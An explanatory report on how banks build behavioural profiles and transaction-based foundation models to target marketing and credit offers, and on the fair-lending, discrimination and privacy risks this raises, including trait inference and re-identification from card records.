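# Privacy and fairness risks in targeted marketing and credit offers based on bank customers' behaviour

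## What is a behavioural profile, and where does marketing end and lending begin?

Banks and payment companies record nearly everything customers do with their accounts, and many use these records to choose which customers hear about which card, loan or credit limit. The raw record is too long for anyone to read, so the bank condenses it into a behavioural profile, which is a record or set of scores describing the customer, computed from the customer's activity. A profile might hold a customer's average balance, the number of late payments in the past year and an estimate of how likely the customer is to open an email about loans. It builds up through ordinary use of the account, whether or not the customer ever wants to borrow, whereas a customer fills in an application form knowingly, on one day and for one purpose.

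Analysts have usually built profiles by hand, deciding which facts to extract and repeating the work for each new question. Several companies now train one large model on customers' raw histories instead. *EventGPT* (2026), a paper on such models, names the digital banks Nubank and Revolut, the card network Visa, and Britain's Starling Bank, which plans to deploy in 2027 a model trained on 15 billion transactions. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes Revolut's model, trained on 24 billion events in 26 million customer records from 111 countries.

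### One month in one account

Ana, an invented customer, keeps her current account and credit card with one bank and uses its app. On the 1st her employer pays her salary. The bank records the amount, currency, sender and time, and after a few months it can tell when she gets paid, how steady her income is and whether she has changed jobs. On the 3rd she pays her rent, transferring the same sum to the same recipient every month, so the bank can work out that she probably rents her home and how much of her pay is left afterwards.

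On the 9th she buys something at a pharmacy with her card. The bank gets the name of the shop, the amount, the time and a merchant category code (a number that marks the type of business), but it does not normally see what she bought. One visit means very little, but frequent visits alongside payments to a clinic begin to suggest something about her health, which she has never mentioned to her bank.

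Her card payment is due on the 18th and she makes it on the 20th. The bank logs the due date, the payment date, the amount, and whether she cleared the balance or left part of it to gather interest. Of all the month's records, these are the most relevant to whether she is likely to repay a loan. On the 24th she opens the loan page in the app, starts an application and gives up halfway. The app logs the screens she visited and when, even though no money has moved.

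To this stream of events the bank adds facts that change slowly, such as how long she has held the account, her type of plan and the region where she lives. The combined data can serve very different purposes. Ostroukhov and colleagues tested a single pretrained model on credit scoring, fraud detection, product recommendation and predicting which customers would be profitable. They also tested whether it could predict which customers who had abandoned a credit application, like Ana on the 24th, would open a message inviting them back. These offline tests on internal data show that one summary of a customer can serve both marketing and lending, but not that Revolut uses it for both. Ostroukhov and colleagues also note that regulation limits which data a bank may use for certain decisions.

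### Three decisions

A bank that holds Ana's profile can use it for three separate decisions. The contact decision settles whether she hears from the bank at all, for instance whether a notification about loans reaches her phone on the 25th. The offer decision settles what the notification contains: say, a fixed loan at 8% or an overdraft at 35%. The approval decision arises only if she applies, and settles whether the bank lends. (How a bank gets from her payments to any of these is a matter of predictive models.)

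A lender can choose which offer to make at the moment a person contacts it. *From Catalogs to Clicks* (Evans and Miller, 2019), an article by two lawyers at the US Federal Reserve Board, describes a multinational card issuer that scored people as they rang its call centre. The company used the score to decide which card to offer, and it sent callers with a high predicted value straight to an agent and the others to an overflow centre.

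Approval gets the most scrutiny, partly for legal reasons. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination against an applicant, and a person who has received no offer has usually not applied. The gap is clearest for pre-screened offers, which a lender sends to people it has chosen in advance from credit data. The Federal Reserve (2003) noted that supervisors and consumer groups had long worried that Regulation B, the rule that implements the Act, generally did not cover this kind of marketing, so a lender who used race or sex to keep people off the list would not necessarily break it. In its final rule that year, the Federal Reserve took the modest step of requiring lenders to keep the wording of a consumer offer, the selection criteria and any complaints for 25 months, according to the text reproduced by BankersOnline.

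Two decades later, *Fair Lending* (2023), the examiners' handbook of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, still confined its analysis of discriminatory pre-screened offers to home loans, because a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, covers those. But the handbook treats a mailing list that leaves out or targets people by race or sex as a warning sign for any kind of loan, and the FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Examination Manual* (2025), written for its own examiners, includes a checklist question about this. Regulation B also bars lenders from discouraging would-be applicants, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers the rule, narrowed that ban in April 2026. Two civil rights and community groups have sued to undo the change. According to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*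 (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation that represents the plaintiffs, the older wording had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities.

The line between marketing and lending also matters in practice because unequal treatment is easier to notice in lending. A rejected applicant knows about the decision, and the bank has a file that an examiner can compare with the files of accepted applicants, but a customer who never received an offer seldom knows that one existed.

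Who applies for credit depends largely on whom the bank contacts and what it offers them. Suppose a bank has 1,000 male and 1,000 female customers with identical credit records, and emails a card offer to 400 of the men and 100 of the women. One in ten recipients applies, and nobody applies without an email. If the bank approves 80% of applicants of each sex, it issues 32 cards to men and 8 to women. A check of approval rates alone would not reveal this fourfold difference.

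### Lending without an application

Pre-screened offers, which often reach customers under the label "pre-approved", are a common practice that combines marketing with lending. The lender typically gives its criteria to a credit reporting agency, a company that holds people's credit files, and the agency lists the people who meet them. Much of the credit judgement therefore takes place before the customer has asked for anything, and people left off the list have been screened out without knowing it.

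The other is the credit limit increase that the customer did not request. *More Credit, More Debt* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) uses Federal Reserve data covering more than 70% of the US credit card market. About 12% of cards get a higher limit each year, which adds some $160 billion of available credit, roughly half as much as new accounts add. Banks initiate about 80% of these increases. In those cases, the bank decides to lend more, and takes on more credit risk, without an application from the customer.

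The increases also follow behaviour closely. Each quarter, banks raised the limits of almost 4% of customers who carry a balance from month to month, compared with 2% of those who always pay in full. Both groups received increases they had asked for equally often, so the gap comes from the banks' own choices. Bord and colleagues could not see the algorithms, but they plausibly infer that the gap exists because customers who pay interest bring in most of the profit on credit cards.

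Countries differ on whether to treat a credit limit increase as marketing or lending. US rules leave lenders almost free to raise limits. Britain restricts increases for customers who have been in persistent debt for more than 12 months. Canada, Singapore and New Zealand require the customer's consent, and Australia prohibits unsolicited increases, according to the slides *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (2026). The slides also list the EU as about to require consent. A consent rule in effect brings back a small application step.

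### Terms for unequal treatment

Most of the vocabulary for describing unfair offers comes from American fair-lending law. A *protected characteristic* is a trait for which the law forbids or restricts different treatment. For example, a bank may not refuse a woman a credit card because she is divorced. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The Fair Housing Act adds disability and having children for home loans. The protection for age is partial, since lenders may favour applicants aged 62 or over.

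A *proxy* is a permitted piece of data that carries information about a protected characteristic. If a bank mails a card offer only to certain postcodes in a segregated city, its mailing list will divide people largely by race, even if the bank holds no data on race.

*Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender can do this without being prejudiced or consciously intending to discriminate. In the OCC's example, a bank offered a card with a limit of up to $750 to applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 to applicants over 30.

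*Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. For example, a bank that refuses, for no good business reason, to make home loans under $60,000 may shut out many buyers of one race because houses are cheaper where they live. A bank can defend a rule by arguing that it serves a legitimate need that no less discriminatory rule would serve as well. The doctrine's standing in US law is now in dispute. The OCC has stopped enforcing it, and the CFPB's April 2026 rule drops it under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*, 2026). The lawsuit over that rule also challenges this change.

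*Steering* means directing some customers to worse products than those promoted to others, when both groups would qualify for the same ones. For example, a bank's app might promote a high-fee card to one customer and a cheap card to another with the same credit record. US law forbids steering based on race, sex or another protected characteristic. According to Evans and Miller, this holds even if the steered customers suffered no measurable loss.

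### Harms, and the case for targeting

A bank can harm people by leaving them out of good offers or by targeting them with bad ones. Meyer (2018), in *The Ethics of Consumer Credit*, calls these wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion.

Evans and Miller contrast exclusion with the Sears mail-order catalogue of the Jim Crow era. Black customers in the rural American South faced higher prices and a poorer choice in local shops. The catalogue offered them the same goods as white customers, and credit without the local store's markup, because the seller could not see who was ordering. Targeted advertising removes that anonymity. Not everyone without a credit card has been excluded, though. *Financial Inclusion in the United States* (2025), a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, acknowledges that some people stay outside the financial system partly by preference.

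The two harms can also reinforce each other. Sociologists use the term predatory inclusion for access on exploitative terms, and *Predatory Inclusion in Consumer Credit* applies it to payday loans, which are small, short-term and very expensive. Black households in the United States are more than twice as likely as white households to use them, and the study attributes this to their exclusion from ordinary credit rather than to a lack of financial knowledge. Checks on approval are badly suited to catching this harm because they test for wrongful refusals, and these borrowers were approved.

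Figures on marketing volume do not show whether sending credit offers to more people helps or harms them. US card issuers mailed more than 400 million offers a month in 2023 and 2024, nearly 30% of them to people with below-prime credit scores. *Facts Matter*, a commentary from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, presents this as healthy competition for customers whom banks might otherwise ignore. It may be, depending on the interest rates and fees offered.

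Profiling customers is a separate harm, to their privacy, even if no offer follows. Ana paid at the pharmacy to get her medicine, and the bank learned of it because it had to process the payment. If the bank then uses that purchase to estimate what she might buy next, it is using the information in a way she did not intend and probably did not expect. She could object even if she received an excellent loan as a result. Removing names from the data, as Revolut did before training its model, does not entirely solve the problem, because a bank that wants to send Ana an offer must at some point connect the score to her.

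There is still a reasonable case for targeting. Customers get fewer irrelevant offers, which some prefer. Contacting only the people likely to accept costs the lender less, and the lender could use the saving to offer cheaper credit or may equally keep it. The largest benefit goes to people with thin credit files, meaning little or no borrowing history on which to base a conventional credit score. Evans and Miller note that banks and other lenders are exploring whether other kinds of data could bring creditworthy people in this group into the market.

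Behaviour on an existing card already does something similar for people with poor scores. Bord and colleagues found that US customers with scores below 600 start with an average credit limit of $700, and that five years later the average is $2,700. The lender starts with a low limit, watches how customers spend and repay, and raises it for those who manage their credit well, which can help a household get through a bad month. A lender barred from looking at that behaviour would probably leave such customers at $700 or refuse them the card.

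## How do banks turn payments, browsing and missed payments into an offer?

To turn Ana's payments into a loan notification, a bank collects raw events, condenses them into features or an embedding (a list of numbers that summarises her history), computes scores, ranks the possible offers and contacts her. What she does next, even if she ignores the offer, becomes training data for the bank's next models. Most of the published detail comes from the companies' own researchers, who decide what to disclose.

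### From customer segments to embeddings

One long-established method sorts customers by recency (days since the last transaction), frequency (number of transactions) and monetary value (total spent). Analysts commonly score each from 1 to 5, which produces 125 possible segments whatever the data look like. *Segmenting Bank Customers via RFM Model and Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Aliyev, Ahmadov and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to card transactions at Unibank in Azerbaijan. Aliyev and colleagues found the scoring too crude and used an algorithm that groups customers with similar values. Its five groups included active customers who spent heavily and once-frequent customers whom the bank had almost lost.

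Credit risk analysts have published work on clustering late payments since at least 1992. In *Identification of Credit Risk Based on Cluster Analysis of Account Behaviours*, Bakoben, Bellotti and Adams (2017) grouped 494 British credit card accounts by how monthly repayments and the share of the credit limit in use moved together over time. One of the three clusters, with 27% of the accounts, held the customers whose missed payments kept increasing, although the algorithm had no data on missed payments. Bakoben and colleagues suggested using such clusters for risk scorecards and separate marketing strategies.

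Baldassini and Rodríguez Serrano (2018) describe *client2vec*, an internal tool at the Spanish bank BBVA for quickly building models of customer behaviour. They reduced a year of each customer's transactions to 70 numbers, one per category, such as utilities or car insurance. They then trained a model to restore these numbers after random deletions, so it had to learn which kinds of spending go together. The restored numbers serve as the customer's embedding, so customers with similar habits have similar embeddings.

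BBVA found that grouping customers by these embeddings produced groups whose spending was about 62% more uniform than in segments based on age, gender, income range and location. Using raw yearly totals alone achieved 59%. This shows that demographic data are a poor guide to how people spend, but it doesn't rule out inferring personal characteristics from spending.

In a marketing test, Baldassini and Rodríguez Serrano started with 1,000 customers who had BBVA car insurance and searched 300,000 others for similar profiles. The search beat random selection, but it also returned many people without the policy. Many of these were paying for petrol, tolls or repairs, so they probably owned cars insured elsewhere. A bank selling car insurance would want to contact them.

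### Building an embedding from raw events

*FinTRec* (Katariya, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an older advertising model at the US bank Capital One whose hand-built features included counts of logins and product-page visits over the past 7, 14 and 30 days. Nubank's credit model had 291 inputs, including average spending and credit bureau scores, according to *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025). Features like these capture only the patterns their designers thought to look for.

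PRAGMA, the model that Revolut's researchers published in April 2026, starts from the events themselves. Ostroukhov and colleagues built it in five steps.

1. **Collecting the records.** The 24 billion events from 26 million user records span 25 months between 2023 and 2025. They are transactions, movements through the app, trades and messages from the company. The researchers added slower-changing facts about each customer, including the date of the first top-up.

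2. **Cutting events into tokens.** A token is a small unit of data, much like a word fragment in a language model. Each token in PRAGMA combines a key, a value and a time. Ana's pharmacy visit might yield a token with the key "merchant category", the value "pharmacy" and the time of the payment. Amounts go into buckets with other sums of similar size, because splitting a number into digits would lose its magnitude. Common categories get one token each, and free text breaks into fragments. Time enters both as the gap before the customer's latest event and as the hour, weekday and day of the month.

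3. **Combining the events.** One part of the model condenses each event into a vector (a list of numbers), and another does the same for the slower-changing facts. A third part combines these vectors in order, using at most the latest 6,500 events. The result is an embedding for the whole customer.

4. **Masked training.** The researchers hid parts of each record and trained the model to restore them. They hid individual tokens, whole events, and sometimes every value of a given field. If they hid the type of shop Ana visited on the 9th, the model would have to infer it from the amount, the time and the rest of her history. Nobody needs to label customers as good or bad for this, since the record itself supplies the answers. It is the idea behind client2vec, now applied to individual events in order.

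5. **Adapting the model to each task.** The researchers could leave the main model, or backbone, untouched and fit a simple formula to its embeddings, which takes minutes. Alternatively, they could train a small set of extra weights, equal to 2–4% of the model's size. Either way, every task draws on the same backbone, from credit scoring to re-engaging people who abandoned a credit application.

PayPal's *SAGA* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) has the narrower purpose of choosing what to promote. It combines events from checkout, transfers between people, the app, push notifications, email and account management. Each event becomes seven tokens: a separator, the place where the event happened, the product family, the product, the customer's apparent intent, the type of interaction and the merchant category. If Ana were a PayPal customer, her abandoned loan application might read as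 app, credit, loan, apply, click, with no merchant. The interaction token shows whether she only saw an advertisement or clicked or acted on it, and for payments it records an amount range.

SAGA trains by predicting what comes next and can use about 146 recent events at a time. Pang and colleagues also tested which data helped, and found that adding payment data didn't always improve targeting. A version trained only on app and message activity improved the ranking of offers at one placement in the app. Adding transactions made the ranking worse at two of the three placements, and only the full mix of data gave the best results at all three.

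Nubank's nuFormer also predicts the next token, using the amount, date and description of each transaction. Braithwaite and colleagues then train it together with conventional features, including credit bureau scores, to predict defaults. Visa has published two models. Yeh, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained the one in *TREASURE* on about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders, and it predicts the next payment's merchant, place and amount, among other things. The model in *TransactionGPT* (2025) predicts the next payment's merchant, merchant category, amount and time since the previous payment. Neither paper tests lending decisions, but both models turn card histories into embeddings that other systems can use.

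### Propensity, uplift and lifetime value

An embedding does not say what to offer anyone. For that, a bank needs scores, and the simplest is propensity, the chance that a customer takes the product after being contacted:

propensity(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = 1)

Here x is the customer's profile, Y = 1 means the customer takes the product, and T = 1 means the bank contacts the customer. Many propensity models leave out T and predict only who will buy.

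Uplift is the difference that the contact makes:

uplift(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = x, T = 0)

Uplift is the change in a customer's chance of signing up that results from contacting them. A bank can't observe it for any one person, because it either contacts that person on a given day or doesn't. The cleanest way to estimate uplift is to contact a random part of a group, leave the rest alone and compare similar customers in the two parts. Uplift can be negative if a message annoys people who would otherwise have signed up.

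Propensity and uplift scores can rank the same people in opposite orders. Suppose Ben has a 5% chance of taking a loan if the bank doesn't contact him and a 6% chance if it does, while contact raises Carla's chance from 0.5% to 3%. A propensity model ranks Ben first because he is more likely to take the loan if contacted, but an uplift model ranks Carla first because contact raises her chance by 2.5 percentage points and his by only 1.

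| | 10,000 customers like Ben | 10,000 customers like Carla |
|---|---|---|
| Loans without contact | 500 | 50 |
| Loans with contact | 600 | 300 |
| Extra loans from contact | 100 | 250 |
| Cost per extra loan, at 50p per contact | £50 | £20 |

If the bank contacts people like Ben, its campaign report will show 600 loans, but 500 of these customers would have borrowed anyway. Uplift is the better guide to spending a marketing budget, but it also steers the bank towards people who would not otherwise have borrowed. Some of them didn't know about a good product, while others had been managing without debt.

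Customer lifetime value estimates what the relationship is worth to the bank. A standard version is:

LTV(x) = Σₜ rₜ · mₜ / (1 + d)ᵗ − c

The sum runs over future years t, where rₜ is the probability that the customer is still with the bank, mₜ is that year's expected profit after funding costs and loan losses, d is the discount rate, and c is the cost of acquiring the customer. For example, suppose a cardholder brings in £60 of profit a year and has a 100%, 80% and 64% chance of still being with the bank in years one, two and three. With a discount rate of 10% and an acquisition cost of £40, the cardholder is worth about £83 over those three years.

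The value of each loan can reverse the order again. If a loan to Ben earns the bank £300 and one to Carla earns £100, contacting Ben brings in an expected £3.00 and contacting Carla £2.50, before the cost of the message. A bank that multiplies uplift by value favours customers who are easy to persuade and profitable.

Revolut's tests include versions of all three scores. For product recommendation, the model predicts which products a customer will soon take up, given a particular message. For lifetime value, it predicts the probability that a customer will generate any gross profit at all, often from only a couple of weeks of activity. In the uplift test, the aim was to find which messaging strategy would best bring back people who had abandoned a credit application. These are the gains that Ostroukhov and colleagues report for the largest version of PRAGMA over Revolut's own task-specific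 models:

| Task | Measure | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring (default within 12 months) | PR-AUC | +130.2% |
| Credit scoring (default within 12 months) | ROC-AUC | +12.4% |
| Product recommendation | mAP | +40.5% |
| Opening a message about an abandoned application | PR-AUC | +79.4% |
| Choosing the best message (uplift) | AUUC | +163.7% |
| Lifetime value | PR-AUC | +1.8% |

PR-AUC measures how well a model identifies rare cases, here the customers who default, without too many false alarms. ROC-AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. mAP measures how close the right products are to the top of the list. AUUC, the area under the uplift curve, measures how many extra responses a company would get by treating customers in order of predicted uplift.

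Revolut withholds the absolute figures as commercially sensitive, so the percentages are hard to interpret. PR-AUC cannot exceed 1, so the old credit model scored at most 0.43. A gain of 130.2% could be a rise from 0.05 to about 0.12 or from 0.40 to 0.92. The AUUC figure may exaggerate the improvement even more, since a weak uplift model can start close to zero. Another measure from the same uplift test, which estimates the average outcome if the model had chosen the messages, rose by only 10.8%.

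### Ranking the offers and contacting the customer

A customer may have a score for every product, but a phone screen has room for only a few. At Capital One, 99% of sessions show at most five items. When a customer opens the app, the system retrieves an embedding that it computed overnight, adds newer activity and considers only items for which the customer is eligible. The data pipeline also takes account of customers who have opted out of marketing. The system then ranks the items within about a tenth of a second, using this formula from Katariya and colleagues:

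score = λ₁ · urgency + λ₂ · P(click) + λ₃ · P(conversion) · value

A conversion is an action such as opening an account, and its value is the present value, in dollars, of what the bank expects to earn from it. The campaign's owner sets urgency as a number, and the bank chooses the λ weights.

Suppose the bank can show Ana either a loan or a savings account, and the weights are 1 for expected value, 10 for the chance of a click and 1 for urgency. She has a 2% chance of clicking on the loan and a 0.5% chance of taking it, and the loan is worth $400 to the bank, so its score is 10 × 0.02 + 0.005 × 400 = 2.2. For the savings account, the chances are 4% and 1% and the value is $60, so its score is 10 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 60 = 1.0. Ana would see the loan first, even though she is twice as likely to take the savings account. If the campaign owner gives the savings account an urgency of 1.5, its score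 rises to 2.5 and she would see it first.

People still make important choices in an automated system. At Capital One, product owners choose the weights in the ranking formula after simulating their effect on clicks and profit. The formula contains no term for what the offer is worth to the customer. It also uses the probability of conversion rather than how much showing the item raises that probability, so an item can rank highly because of people who would have signed up anyway. The bank separately tracks some warning signs, including fraud reports, calls soon after a session and whether customers pay their card bills on time.

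PayPal tested one of the newer models, SAGA, in live experiments by adding its embeddings to the existing ranking model for one group of customers and keeping the old version for a control group. At one placement in the app, clicks rose by 5.05% and conversions by 1.53%. At another, clicks fell by 0.06%, which was not statistically significant. These are relative changes, so a 5.05% rise would take a click rate of 2.00% to about 2.10%. Pang and colleagues do not report how many customers took part.

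Simulated gains can shrink considerably with real customers. When Capital One added embeddings of customers' financial histories to its older model, present value rose by up to 37.5% in simulation but by 10% in the live test. FinTRec, the newer model, raised it by up to 41.5% in simulation, and the live result was still pending when the paper came out. Revolut's gains also come from offline tests, so they too may overstate what customers and the company would notice.

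### How the response becomes training data

Ana's reaction to the offer, even if she ignores it, is a new event. If she clicks, the bank can record a success within seconds. If she opens an account two weeks later, the bank has to decide whether the advertisement led her to do so. Capital One's pipeline allows a different period for counting such responses for each type of product, 15 to 60 days in one illustration. PRAGMA and SAGA both use the company's own messages to customers as input, so past marketing becomes part of the behavioural profile.

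A marketing model could learn that a certain kind of customer readily accepts loans well before the bank knows whether those customers can repay them. Nubank's model predicts whether a customer will be 65 days late on a payment six months after the score date, and Revolut's credit task has a 12-month horizon. By contrast, Capital One trains its advertising model on 90 days of app and web activity.

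The data also have gaps where the bank has made no offers. Capital One's click model learns only from items that customers clicked, and nobody can click on an advertisement they never saw. If an early model gives people like Ana's neighbour a low score, the bank doesn't show them the card, they generate no clicks, and the next model gets no new data that could raise their score. If these customers mostly share a protected characteristic, the gap can become a difference between groups. Showing some offers at random would interrupt the cycle and provide the comparison that uplift models need, though the bank would lose some sales in the short run.

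### One representation for both risk and marketing

The published models overlap in what they do, although only some of them cover both lending and marketing:

| Model | Risk and fraud tasks | Marketing tasks | Live evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAGMA, Revolut (Ostroukhov and colleagues) | Credit scoring, fraud | Products, messages, lifetime value | None reported |
| SAGA, PayPal (Pang and colleagues) | None | Ranking offers in the app | Gain at one placement, no significant change at another |
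| nuFormer, Nubank (Braithwaite and colleagues) | Default after a credit limit increase, lending risk | None reported; also predicts income and spending | In use for over 100 million customers |
| TREASURE, Visa (Yeh and colleagues) | Abnormal payments (+111%) | Merchant recommendation (+104%) | None reported |
| TransactionGPT, Visa (*TransactionGPT*) | Abnormal payments (+22%) | Predicting the next purchase | None reported |
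| FinTRec, Capital One (Katariya and colleagues) | None | Ranking advertisements and service messages | Pending |

Pang and colleagues describe nuFormer as a recommendation model, but the current version of Nubank's paper contains no recommendation results. The model's main use still falls between lending and marketing. Every day, it estimates whether each customer would default if the bank raised their credit limit.

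Revolut uses PRAGMA's shared representation for different tasks but adapts it separately to each one, and the tasks draw on different parts of the record. Adding slower-changing facts, such as plan and account age, improved credit scoring by 31.8% on PR-AUC in the smallest version. The same facts made predictions of who would open a message about an abandoned application 3.0% worse. Recent behaviour was apparently enough for the marketing task.

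Sharing means that information gathered for one purpose can easily be used for another. Ana's browsing in the app or an email she opened can influence the embedding behind her credit score, and her late card payment can influence which advertisements she sees. Using late payments to choose advertisements might protect her if the bank stops promoting loans to people who are struggling. It could also help the bank find profitable customers who pay late and run up interest but rarely default.

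Embeddings also make it harder to keep particular data out of particular decisions. A compliance officer who objects to one of 291 named features can ask for its removal, but no single number in an embedding corresponds to the pharmacy visit. To keep the visit out of credit decisions, the bank would have to remove it from the record and compute a separate embedding. Some of the information may survive even then, because masked training teaches a model to infer missing fields from the remaining ones. Ostroukhov and colleagues do not explain how a shared model would respect the legal limits on using certain data for certain decisions.

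A flaw in a shared backbone model can spread to every task built on it. If the model summarises recent immigrants' finances poorly because their histories are short, both their credit scores and their offers may suffer. But a shared model gives auditors one obvious place to look for such flaws.

None of these six papers breaks down its evaluation results by sex, age, ethnicity or any other demographic group. Katariya and colleagues cite fair-lending law as a reason for tracing which of a customer's visits led to a recommendation, but this explains one recommendation at a time and can't show whether men and women receive different ones. Average gains can't show differences between groups either. If men and women are equally numerous and had clicked equally often before, a 5% overall rise in clicks could consist of a 12% rise among men and a 2% fall among women.

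## What can a bank's profile reveal about a person?

A card payment's merchant name, category code, amount and time can each point to something the customer has never told the bank. The category code alone is sometimes enough, because the standard list has separate codes for political organisations (8651), religious organisations (8661) and betting (7995). The merchant's name can be more specific. A payment to a pharmacy could be for plasters, but a payment to a fertility clinic is probably for fertility care.

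The amounts and timing of transactions are also revealing. A monthly transfer to a church of exactly a tenth of someone's salary suggests tithing. Deposits at a betting site within hours of payday, followed by a cash advance a week later, suggest a gambling problem more strongly than the yearly total spent on bets. Returned direct debits, payments to payday lenders and a switch from paying off a card balance in full to paying only the minimum suggest financial distress. If Ana's salary doesn't arrive on the 1st as usual, the bank can suspect that she has lost her job.

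All these clues can mislead. Ana may collect her mother's prescriptions, and people give to a mosque's earthquake appeal without being Muslim. How much a bank can learn from such clues therefore has to be measured.

### Automatic labels at a Japanese bank

At one major Japanese bank, marketing staff used to read individual customers' transactions and write short descriptions by hand. *From "Who Is This User?" to "What Does This Purchase Mean?"* (Mitsuhashi, Morimura and Ito, 2026) describes the system that replaced this manual work and now profiles tens of millions of customers.

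Running a language model on every customer's history would cost too much, so the system instead interprets about 50,000 common payment patterns. Each pattern consists of a business and whether the customer pays it or receives money from it. The model first works out what the business does, with a web search if necessary. It then proposes descriptions of the people who fit the pattern, each with a score from 0 to 1. The system groups these descriptions into about 149 tags, which staff can search in ordinary language.

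When customers paid one company that offers housekeeping, babysitting and care for the elderly, the leading guess was that they were busy two-income couples with children (0.45), followed by people caring for a relative (0.25). When the company paid a customer, the leading guess was that the customer worked there (0.50). The average customer has only about five transactions in six months, yet Mitsuhashi and colleagues estimate that more than 99.9% of customers have at least one tagged transaction. The tags' themes include medical care, inheritance planning and changes in family life. Staff working by hand had never tried to find customers who had recently paid a wedding venue or a maternity clinic.

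The designers left sexual orientation out of the system on ethical grounds. This restriction matters, but the model also writes free-text descriptions that nobody listed in advance, and some of these may still hint at a person's sexual orientation.

### How accurate are the guesses?

Mitsuhashi and colleagues did not publish accuracy figures for the bank's customers. They tested the method on a public dataset of Amazon purchases by Americans who had also answered a survey about themselves. Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, had already trained simple models on 4,248 people from the same dataset. The table gives the results as AUC, the ranking measure Revolut used for credit scoring (ROC-AUC). Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

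| Trait or event | AUC | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.91 | Berke and colleagues |
| Black | 0.81 | Berke and colleagues |
| Smoker in the household | 0.73 | Berke and colleagues |
| Diabetes in the household | 0.61 | Berke and colleagues |
| Became pregnant | 0.78 | Mitsuhashi and colleagues |
| Had a child | 0.74 | Mitsuhashi and colleagues |
| Uses a wheelchair | 0.71 | Mitsuhashi and colleagues |
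| Divorced | 0.57 | Mitsuhashi and colleagues |
| Moved home | 0.52 | Mitsuhashi and colleagues |
| Lost a job | 0.52 | Mitsuhashi and colleagues |

The results for divorce, moving and job loss are statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The diabetes result is weak partly because the survey asked about everyone in the household. When Berke and colleagues kept only people who lived alone and didn't share their account, its AUC rose to 0.82.

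A model with an AUC of 0.78 can be wrong about most of the people it flags, because AUC does not measure the share of correct predictions. In the pregnancy test, 145 of 3,781 people (3.8%) had become pregnant. Suppose a marketer contacts the tenth of people with the highest scores. If the scores follow bell curves, about 15% of the people contacted will have become pregnant. That is four times the rate in a random list, which would help a campaign for baby products, but the label would still be wrong for about 85% of them.

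A bank usually sees only that Ana spent £30 at Amazon, not that she bought prenatal vitamins. But it can see when wages stop, which a shop cannot, so we can't conclude much about banks from the failure to detect job loss in shopping data. Research on bank data is older and narrower. Mitsuhashi and colleagues mention a study that predicted moving home, childbirth, new relationships and break-ups from 60 million debit transactions. Resheff and Shahar (2017), in *Fusing Multifaceted Transaction Data for User Modeling and Demographic Prediction*, inferred customers' demographics from bank transactions. They noted that many people are reluctant to supply such details because of privacy concerns, but a bank that can infer them doesn't need to ask.

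In the best-known study of personality and bank records, *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?*, Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire (2019) surveyed 2,193 users of a British money management app and linked their answers to two million spending records from the previous year. They sorted the spending into 279 categories, such as supermarkets and insurance, and grouped merchants that often appeared together, such as coffee chains. They then trained a model on 90% of the participants and used it to predict the traits of the other 10%, repeating this until every participant had been in the test group.

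The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged only 0.15 for the five broad personality traits that psychologists commonly use, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. It was 0.33 for materialism and about 0.27 for self-control. Even 0.33 means that spending accounts for only about 11% of the differences in materialism between people. Age and gender alone predicted agreeableness better than spending did, and earlier studies using Facebook likes did considerably better overall. The survey also measured self-control with only one question. In *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, Tovanich, Centellegher and colleagues used a richer set of measures for 1,306 bank customers, including how variable and bursty their spending was, and also found the task difficult.

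A marketer choosing whom to contact needs much less accuracy than a psychologist assessing one person. Gladstone and colleagues found that people with less self-control spent more of their money on bank charges, and warned that firms could target them with advertising for products such as gambling. A bank could also use predictions of self-control to sell overdrafts.

### Finding one person in a dataset without names

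De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, studied three months of credit card records, without names or account numbers, covering 1.1 million people and 10,000 shops in one developed country. They defined a point as the shop and day of one purchase, such as a particular bakery on 23 September. They took a few random points from each person's record and checked how many people in the dataset matched all of them. If only one did, they counted that person as re-identified, because anyone who knew those points could read the rest of the record.

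Knowing four of a person's purchases was enough to single out 90% of people, and knowing the rough price of each purchase raised the risk of being singled out by 22% on average. Women were slightly easier to single out than men (93% against 89%), and people on high incomes easier than those on low incomes (93% against 88%).

The researchers then made the data coarser by replacing each shop with a group of 350 nearby shops and each day with a 15-day window, and by putting prices into wide bands. Four points now singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten points still singled out more than 80%. A neighbour is unlikely to know ten of Ana's purchases, but a company that tracks her phone's location might.

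Critics objected that the 1.1 million people were only a sample. An article published by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, suggested that they might be 5% of a population of 22 million cardholders. Suppose every cardholder in the country shares the same four points with exactly two others. Each of those two has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so about 90% of the people in it (0.95 × 0.95) would look unique even though nobody in the country was. Someone who found a single record matching Ana's four points would then have only a one-in-three chance that it was hers.

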